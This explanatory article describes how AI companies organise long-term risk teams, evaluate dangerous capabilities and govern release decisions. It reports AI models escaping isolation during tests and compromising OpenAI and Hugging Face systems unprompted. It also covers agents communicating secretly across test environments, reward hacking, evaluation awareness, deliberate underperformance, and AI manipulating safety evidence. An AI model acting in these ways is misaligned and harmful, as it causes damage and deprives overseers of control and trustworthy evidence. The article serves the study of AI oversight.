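# Long-term risk teams inside AI companies: how they are organised, what they are meant to do, and why their staffing is hard to track

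## The kinds of long-term risk team and where they came from

Long-term risk teams are groups inside AI companies whose main task is to study or reduce catastrophic risks from present or future AI systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had at least one for most of its history. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has one whose origins are just as old. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began as a group of researchers who had done this kind of work at OpenAI and Google. Members of these teams test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, look for ways to keep very capable systems under human control, and advise on how companies and governments should prepare. The teams often change names, and much of the same work happens outside them, so defining one takes some care.

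### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability then available. That level changes over time, and legislators have wanted a definition based on something they can measure. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, uses computing power. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the law in an archive of AI policy documents. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, presumably because legislators did not expect the threshold to remain suitable.

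Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, for example from mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. California's definition covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model must also have contributed materially to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere.

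Many researchers in the field are concerned with far larger harms. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned of "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their AGI Safety and Alignment Team as Google DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Two people who both say they work on catastrophic risk may therefore mean harms that differ in size by a factor of a hundred million.

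Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Small failures of alignment are easy to produce. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent that learned the video game Pong from human judgements of its play. When the judgements stopped too early in training, the agent settled on knocking the ball back and forth without either side ever scoring, because that scored highly on its learned measure of success. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's first safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that the same kind of thing could go wrong in a simple game-playing agent and in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He thought that a failure in AGI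 might quickly cause a great deal of harm.

### Function, team and staff

News reports about safety at AI companies often fail to distinguish between functions, named teams and staff. A function is a piece of work, such as testing whether a new model can help design a pathogen. A named team is a unit on the organisation chart, with a manager and a reporting line, the chain of managers through which the team's findings reach decision-makers. The staff are the people who do the work, wherever they appear on the chart.

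Safety work can spread beyond the team that originally did much of it, as it has at Google. The company has a safety framework, a written policy linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards required before training or release continues. When Google DeepMind published the first version in 2024, much of the work behind it took place inside the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, that work involved "a huge number of teams across Google". The original team still does part of it, but a list of its members would leave out many of the people now involved. In some companies, no separate safety team oversees the work, and people in research or product teams do it, an arrangement known as embedded safety work.

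Individual staff don't always work on a single function either. Amodei told Wiblin that he mainly worked on safety, but also did research to keep up with where AI was going, including a project on transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to help with another) that he called "a little bit safety motivated". Personnel departments measure divided time like this in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time person. Ten engineers who each spend one day a week on safety testing count as two FTEs, even if none of them is on a safety team.

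The confusion does the most damage when a team closes or seems to close. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). They disagreed about whether the team still existed on the organisation chart. Whether anyone still tests the models, and how many of the former testers still do, are separate questions, because a company can continue or end that work with or without a dedicated team.

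### Four kinds of group

Alignment and interpretability groups do the most research-like work. Interpretability groups study what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. In alignment, Google DeepMind's researchers work on what they call amplified oversight, which means finding ways for a weaker overseer, such as a person, to give good training signals to a more capable AI system.

Dangerous-capability evaluation groups test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm or help someone else cause it. Shah and Farquhar mention tests of stealth (the ability to act without a monitor noticing) and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances). Such results go into the assessments that a safety framework calls for.

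Safeguards groups build filters, account checks, usage monitoring and other measures that limit misuse of a model. Governance research groups work on how companies, governments and society should prepare for and manage advanced AI. Miles Brundage led one such group at OpenAI until October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), its job was to think about policies that would help the company and society get ready for AGI.

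A team can fit more than one of these kinds. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers worked on probes, which are small classifiers run on a model's internal activity, and then helped to install them in Google's products as a defence against misuse. During the installation they were doing safeguards work, although they were listed under interpretability on the organisation chart.

### Neighbouring jobs

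Trust and safety work deals with everyday misuse of a product and harm to its users, such as fraud and harassment. It often uses the same tools as a safeguards group. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists a Mitigations group among the laboratory's safety teams and gives banning accounts as an example of its work. Banning an account is trust and safety work if the user was running a scam but catastrophic-risk work if the user wanted a nerve agent, and the same person may well do both.

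AI ethics deals with fairness, bias and the wider social effects of the technology. DeepMind used to present it separately from safety. An older page on the company's website, DeepMind's *Safety and Ethics*, describes safety teams that develop methods for making AI systems reliable and, under a separate heading, a group of ethicists and policy researchers called Ethics & Society. Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the ethics group at its launch, IBTimes UK reported. The two fields are less distinct in a Google DeepMind job advertisement for a research scientist in multimodal alignment, safety and fairness (multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text). Applicants needed experience in modelling how AI and society interact and a strong awareness of alignment and safety research. The person hired could reasonably be counted as either ethics or safety staff.

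Information security staff protect a company's systems and data from intruders. Some of this work matters for catastrophic risk, especially protecting the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and California requires large frontier developers to explain in their published frameworks how they secure the weights of unreleased models. Engineers who build monitors for AI agents working inside the company are harder to classify, because they use security skills to guard against the company's own models rather than intruders. Shah and Farquhar say their team does this work with Google's security teams.

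Public-policy staff argue the company's case to governments, while governance researchers study what governments and companies ought to do and may reach conclusions their employer dislikes. In a young company, one person can do both jobs. In August 2016, OpenAI introduced Jack Clark as Strategy and Communications Director, responsible for "community outreach, policy, communications, and strategy." The two kinds of work also overlap at large companies. In 2026, Google moved a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concerns that the team would lose access and independence.

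### From the first researchers to the named teams of 2023

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave the field much of its early agenda. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems, and listed five practical research problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted, as the Pong agent did a year later. In the same month, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind*, DeepMind produced a framework for "safely interruptible" AI, which guarantees that a machine will not learn to resist people who try to intervene in its learning.

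Amodei moved that summer from Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit in its first year. DeepMind was also hiring, and around the end of 2016 Business Insider reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined its AI safety group. The reporter could not find out when the group had formed and got no immediate reply from DeepMind. He or she relied on a tweet, a LinkedIn profile and the researchers' own websites, and outsiders still track these teams in much the same way.

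By July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 people, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third member due in a few weeks. The two also did what Amodei called "a little bit of strategy stuff", meaning working out how AI organisations might cooperate with each other and with policy makers. So governance research at OpenAI began, at least in part, as a side task for its technical safety researchers. In November TWIML AI's podcast page *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) gave Amodei's title as Team Lead for Safety Research.

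By mid-2017 OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams and said so publicly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) credits "DeepMind's safety team" as its partner, and Leike and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had "a team dedicated to technical AI Safety". In June 2017 the two young teams jointly published a method for teaching an AI system a goal that nobody has written down. A person watches pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. Those choices train a second model, the reward predictor, to estimate how much a person would like any given behaviour, and the first system learns to behave in ways that the predictor scores highly. About 900 judgements were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

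The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train chatbots. Two safety teams had invented it, but it became ordinary product engineering, which is one reason it is so hard to say what counts as safety work.

In December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, who had built its safety team and was by then vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" for a new project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. The same announcement put Mira Murati, a senior vice president, in charge of research, product and partnerships, as part of changes meant to integrate safety with research and product. It presented safety as embedded work, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, called safety a company-wide priority.

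The new project was Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded in 2021 with other former OpenAI researchers, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. The founders told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that most of their employees had worked together before, some of them on safety research, and that they wanted to reunite the group for a "focused research bet" on steerable, interpretable and reliable AI. Given that purpose, much of the company's early research could count as safety work, so the idea of a separate safety team fits it awkwardly.

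OpenAI's alignment work continued with different people. Christiano, who had led its language-model alignment team, left in 2021. Leike arrived from DeepMind the same year and became head of alignment. On 5 July 2023 the company announced Superalignment, a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Its goal was to work out, within four years, how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at great scale. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The new team took over much of the previous alignment team's function and included researchers and engineers from it, along with others from across the company.

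OpenAI said Superalignment's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. It also expected "many teams to contribute" to alignment. Before the end of 2023, it had also set up Preparedness to track and mitigate catastrophic risks from frontier models. OpenAI then had one named team for alignment research and another for dangerous-capability evaluation, until it dissolved Superalignment less than a year later.

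## What the teams are meant to do

Long-term risk teams across the industry have four main jobs: alignment research, dangerous-capability evaluation, governance research and, more recently, monitoring their companies' own AI agents and investigating any misbehaviour. Safeguards groups mostly respond to the results of capability evaluations, so their work is best understood as part of that process.

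### Alignment research and alignment audits

Alignment researchers often start from an open problem, such as how a person can supervise a system more capable than they are, and may have no release date to meet. An alignment audit is narrower. The auditors get a nearly finished model, with records of its training and its behaviour so far. They look for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users or quietly sabotaging a task, while capability testers measure what the model can do.

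Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes plans for alignment assessments that use interpretability as well as observed behaviour, and for adversarial tests of the company's auditing methods. One such test is to deliberately train a flaw into a model and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. Anthropic's main near-term worry is that models that AI companies themselves use heavily could have chances to interfere with the training of their successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

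An audit provides evidence for an argument about risk. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, Anthropic defends eight claims about the danger from misaligned models. One is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". The company gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models went through, and the results of the alignment assessment. Each ground alone supports at most "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

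Anthropic's case combines several modest pieces of evidence that might be wrong for the same reason, which makes them weaker together than if their possible errors were unrelated. A model that recognised when people were testing it could pass the new assessment, and its predecessors could have built up their good record in the same way. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case and concedes that such recognition, known as evaluation awareness, may be more common than it believes. It also concedes that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

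The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch mistakes, but Anthropic's policy notes that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, people have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation well before release, as a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

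Companies have few proven remedies for the problems that even a perfect audit might find. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in high-risk industries. They found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described open research directions instead of mitigations. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticises OpenAI's April 2025 revision, calling it an improvement but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks".

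### Dangerous-capability evaluation, step by step

Capability testers follow their company's safety framework. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its own framework, which described processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023).

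Both companies have since rewritten these documents. Anthropic's policy is now in version 3.4, in force since July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European law, and in August the company said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

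The process starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what the AI system would contribute. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, a person with roughly an undergraduate science degree gets significant help from the AI system in making or obtaining a weapon and using it. In the other, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs uses the system in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who may number only a few hundred. The team develops a new weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of Covid-19.

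The next step is to set a threshold. Google works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each path to severe harm and calls this a Critical Capability Level. In 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but less than severe. OpenAI has thresholds called High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

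Thresholds are often vague. Google's critical level for cyberattacks depends on whether a model gives "sufficient uplift" (extra help) to cause additional expected harm at "severe scale", and two testers could reasonably disagree about both. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because of language like this. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

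In testing, evaluators mainly try not to underestimate the model. A model may do far better with the right tools, more computing time or a more skilful prompt, so evaluators try to draw out its full ability, a process they call elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the features shared by company frameworks. Google also sets alert thresholds to give warning when a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

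OpenAI first runs scalable tests that measure proxies for a dangerous ability. A low score can help rule the ability out. Because a high score does not prove that the model has it, the company also uses resource-intensive third-party evaluations and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. It treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. In some cases, it has acted as though a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

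If a model has reached a threshold, much of the work passes to safeguards staff. Besides adding filters and account checks, they may train the model to refuse certain requests or patch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its restrictions. Somebody then has to test these defences by attacking them. Anthropic already paid outsiders to do this through bug bounties, and it set a goal of developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters.

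The written report covers residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. For misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse before, and whether rival models already offer the same capability with weaker protection. For a model at a critical level, the staff must add a safety case. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

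It makes sense for a single company to compare itself with rivals, because withholding a dangerous capability protects few people if it is already freely available elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' weak safeguards to excuse its own, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

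Then comes the decision. The companies differ a good deal in whom they name at each stage:

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and drafting | No team named in the Frontier Governance Framework | "Internal subject matter experts" | No team named |
| Review before the decision | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and usually trusted outsiders | Internal and external experts, as needed |
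| Approval | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies", for changes to the framework |

Anthropic is the most specific about responsibilities. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, makes sure the policy has enough resources, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of possible violations. But that is one person's role, and the policy does not name the teams that do the testing. OpenAI's governance framework mentions a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness only in a list of people who may propose changes to the document. Google says it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities but does not publish the allocation. The review *Google DeepMind’s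 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

Such gaps were also common before the 2026 revisions. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and the median company scored 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth can't fully explain the low scores. However, the scores measure published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it publishes.

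### From a test result to a release

A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) serves as the system card for a model that Google at first withheld from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks follows the framework closely, moving from threat modelling to an assessment against the critical and tracked levels, then to further tests and independent outside testing. It also covers whether the model recognised tests or underperformed on purpose. These are alignment questions, but they affect how the capability results should be read, because a low score is weak evidence of low capability if the model was holding back.

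OpenAI's Astra is the better case for following one finding through to a decision. *Path to Astra*, an account of the model's capabilities and safeguards that OpenAI published on 1 September 2026 while preparing for release, reported that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A model that reaches that threshold can, with the right tools and access, discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's governance framework defines its top cyber tier in almost the same way. Writing such definitions is a job for a dangerous-capability evaluation group. When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023, it gave the team the job of leading work on the whole framework.

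In August 2026 OpenAI said only that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it paused work on the model. It then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations before designating Astra as Critical, the first time it had given a model that designation. OpenAI uses "we" throughout when stating the result, which could mean Preparedness, another team or several teams together.

The safeguards address two dangers. One is that a user directs Astra to attack somebody, which OpenAI deals with under robustness against cyber abuse, typical work for a safeguards group. The other is that the model attacks something without being told to, which OpenAI deals with under alignment and monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported earlier, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the monitoring has covered all use of Astra with tools since 7 August. Classifiers sample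 every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) that the model processes, and the aim is to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. Building it presumably took alignment researchers, security engineers and people who run the company's computing systems.

OpenAI decided to continue towards release with stronger safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI mentions neither in its statement of the finding, and uses "we" both for whoever ran the tests and for whoever made the designation. Anyone trying to count the staff behind this one result would have to guess at nearly every stage.

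### Governance research

Governance researchers work from existing law and from evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what has gone wrong. They produce forecasts, advice for the company's leaders and proposals for governments.

Some thresholds used in decisions about a particular model depend on forecasting. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

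Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two years' progress in one would therefore be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is different and would probably have a smaller effect, since researchers who are twice as productive do not necessarily make progress twice as fast.

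To apply this test, someone has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without significant help from AI, then decide whether a speed-up came from automation or from extra staff and computing power. Forecasting is most likely to fail here, because nobody can observe that baseline rate directly, and the cause of a speed-up is hard to identify while automation, staff and computing power are all growing at once. Google's comparable threshold, AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", includes no figure, so its forecasters have even more room for judgement.

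Advice to leadership can change the framework itself. Anthropic based the February 2026 rewrite of its policy on a collective action argument. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others continue with weaker ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit to those industry-wide measures unilaterally.

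The reasoning is plausible, but it also suits a company that would prefer not to pause. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so neither the company nor its critics could test the argument against a real case. The change also made it harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to its word, because an intention to lead the industry is less definite than a promise to keep the company's own risk below a fixed level.

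Advice to governments is easier to see, because companies publish much of it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI draws on an investigation of its own models' misconduct to argue for stronger security standards across the industry. It wants governments to require developers, hosting services, users and businesses that offer AI products to secure the systems they control. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic's policy also includes the more specialised task of identifying the most worrying routes to new chemical or biological weapons and recommending to policymakers how to detect and respond to them.

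Governance research at AI companies can be hard to tell apart from lobbying. OpenAI recommends giving advanced AI to cyber defenders, which may well be good policy, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in it because it sells advanced AI. Companies usually publish proposals in their own name or their chief executive's, so readers can't easily tell how much governance researchers contributed or whether public-policy staff changed the researchers' conclusions.

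Governance researchers also lack a fixed place in the release process. Neither Anthropic's nor Google's framework includes a dedicated stage for them, and OpenAI's governance framework puts the legal department in charge of updates. The researchers' influence therefore depends on whether executives ask for their advice and take it, which leaves them vulnerable when a company reorganises and considers closing teams.

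### Investigating incidents and watching AI agents

AI companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote that governance of this internal use appeared to be absent. They were especially worried about models that covertly pursue their own goals while helping to automate AI research. They recommended that each company set up a dedicated Internal Deployment Team to monitor such systems and enforce the company's rules, and a separate board to supervise decisions about internal use.

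By 2026 the companies' frameworks covered at least some internal uses of their models. Google requires a review before high-risk internal deployments of a model that has reached one of its levels for AI research or misalignment. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI's governance framework applies to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. Google and Anthropic do not name a team for daily monitoring, and OpenAI refers only to "response teams" that investigate incidents.

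This job relies mostly on records of what agents did, automated alerts, and reports from employees and outsiders. Anthropic reviews some activity afterwards and uses other measures to block actions as they happen. Later review can be more thorough, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. Blocking has to work quickly, and too many false alarms would make the agents useless to the staff who rely on them.

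When something goes wrong, OpenAI's procedure is to judge how serious it is, notify the right people, establish the cause and extent, contain the damage and then fix the underlying problem. Lawyers or compliance staff presumably help decide whether the company must report the incident to a regulator. The investigators' conclusions can also help evaluators see which abilities they underestimated and give governance researchers evidence for their proposals.

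An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how closely the jobs depend on each other. OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests, which used reduced safeguards so that evaluators could see the models' full abilities. The models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

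OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The rule covers many more models, but it still depends on someone correctly judging how capable each model is.

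OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start to use a model, and further protection against misuse and misalignment after release. That month OpenAI also announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure place to work on site and discussions with employees, so some of the people who check its safety work will work at the company without being on its staff.

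## Where the teams sit in the company

People who test a model for dangerous abilities can rarely stop its release themselves. They tell a manager, and the warning goes from person to person until it reaches someone who can. The team's place in the company determines how many people handle the warning on the way and what each of them would lose if the release were delayed.

A company can organise its long-term risk work in four main ways. It can have a separate safety team that reports to the chief executive, put the team inside its research division, or embed the work in research and product teams. It can also combine any of these three with a board committee or a trust that has power over the managers.

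### How a warning travels

Suppose that a week before a launch, a tester finds that the new model can carry out most of a serious cyberattack without help.

A researcher on a separate team who finds a problem tells the head of safety, who takes the finding straight to the chief executive. Of the three, only the chief executive has a launch to protect, and the chief executive's decision is final unless the board intervenes. The team may also find the problem late, because it depends on researchers elsewhere in the company to tell it about new models and give it access to them.

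OpenAI planned a longer version of this route in its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023. The Preparedness team would collect proposed safeguards from several other teams, and a new Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, would help the leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. An advisory group makes it harder for one executive to suppress a finding because more people have seen it. But Stelling and colleagues point out that under the current framework, OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group.

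In a research division, the tester reports what she finds to her team lead, who tells the head of research. They know the model well and may be able to retrain it themselves. But the head of research is also responsible for building the model, and can ask for another test or settle the matter before anyone outside the division hears of it.

With embedded safety work, the tester is an engineer on the team that is about to launch the model. If she finds a problem that a filter would solve, she and the product lead may have one running by the evening. If the problem calls for a delay of several months, she would normally have to go through the person responsible for the launch. Embedded staff therefore need a way around their managers more than anyone else. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft offers anonymous reporting with protection from retaliation, and xAI promises to protect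 staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Such channels work best when somebody has broken a rule, and help less when people honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is.

A board committee or trust may be able to overrule the chief executive, but its members usually hear about a finding only after managers have summarised it. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they want to hear.

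Warnings can also fail at the start. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compiled a timeline of the weeks before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents in supposedly separate test environments were talking to each other on an improvised message board, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

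In this case, people close to the agents saw the signs and judged them minor, so even a very independent committee might have had nothing to act on. One remedy would be a rule that certain events, such as agents communicating across test environments, are automatically reported to senior people, even if the staff who see them think they are minor.

### Where each developer stood

Companies mix these arrangements and publish more about who makes decisions than about where testers sit in the company. The entries below for Microsoft, Meta and xAI come from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, so they describe what those companies had written down by December 2025.

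| Developer | Latest known arrangement | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, and a committee of the nonprofit's board oversees both. The status of the separate Preparedness team is in dispute | May to September 2026 |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve releases. A trust has the power to elect most of the board | July to October 2026 |
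| Google DeepMind | A safety team works inside the research laboratory, and many other Google teams share the work. Unnamed governance bodies review changes to the framework | April to July 2026 |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives own the risks. There is a Chief Responsible AI Officer, and internal audit covers the framework | December 2025 |
| Meta | A leadership team has a role in risk decisions, with clear criteria for release | December 2025 |
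| xAI | The framework goes some way towards naming risk owners but is vague about who decides on a release | December 2025 |

The OpenAI entry is the least certain because the company disputes reports that it closed its Preparedness team. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage from the OECD, reports that the team's duties went to other groups. For Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the evidence concerns the final approval of releases. A framework can name the executive who approves a release without showing whether the testers work in a separate team or for the product manager.

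### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024. It was led by four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to review his own company's decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left it that September, when it also gained the authority to delay launches. Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, named its chair as the computer scientist Zico Kolter and its other members as Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

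The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions in return for allowing the restructuring. Not For Private Gain considers one of them especially important. It requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require safeguards or halt a release. Kolter has testified that it twice formally requested a delay.

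Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not just existential ones (Fortune, 2025). These could include a model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction and a chatbot that harms its users' mental health. This is a lot of work for four part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help with oversight, although it had hired people to run its charitable grants.

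The group also objected that every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A Foundation director who hears a warning may therefore share responsibility for the commercial plans it would disrupt. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI had agreed that within a year a second director would sit only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former alignment lead, to its board and to the safety committee. He appears to meet that condition because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

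Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thought the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee itself is hard to judge this way. When Not For Private Gain wrote its September update, OpenAI had not published its definition of a safety or security issue, which determines what the committee may approve or block.

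OpenAI has other bodies with narrower roles. Its governance framework makes the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk under European rules. OpenAI also planned an advisory Frontier Risk Council to bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with its teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

### Google DeepMind's review council

Google DeepMind's main long-term risk team works inside a research laboratory, so its warnings presumably go to research managers first. The company has also used an internal review body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Schuett describes as mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI ethics principles. A council set up to check whether projects fit a set of principles may not have the people to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good, which is a quite different task.

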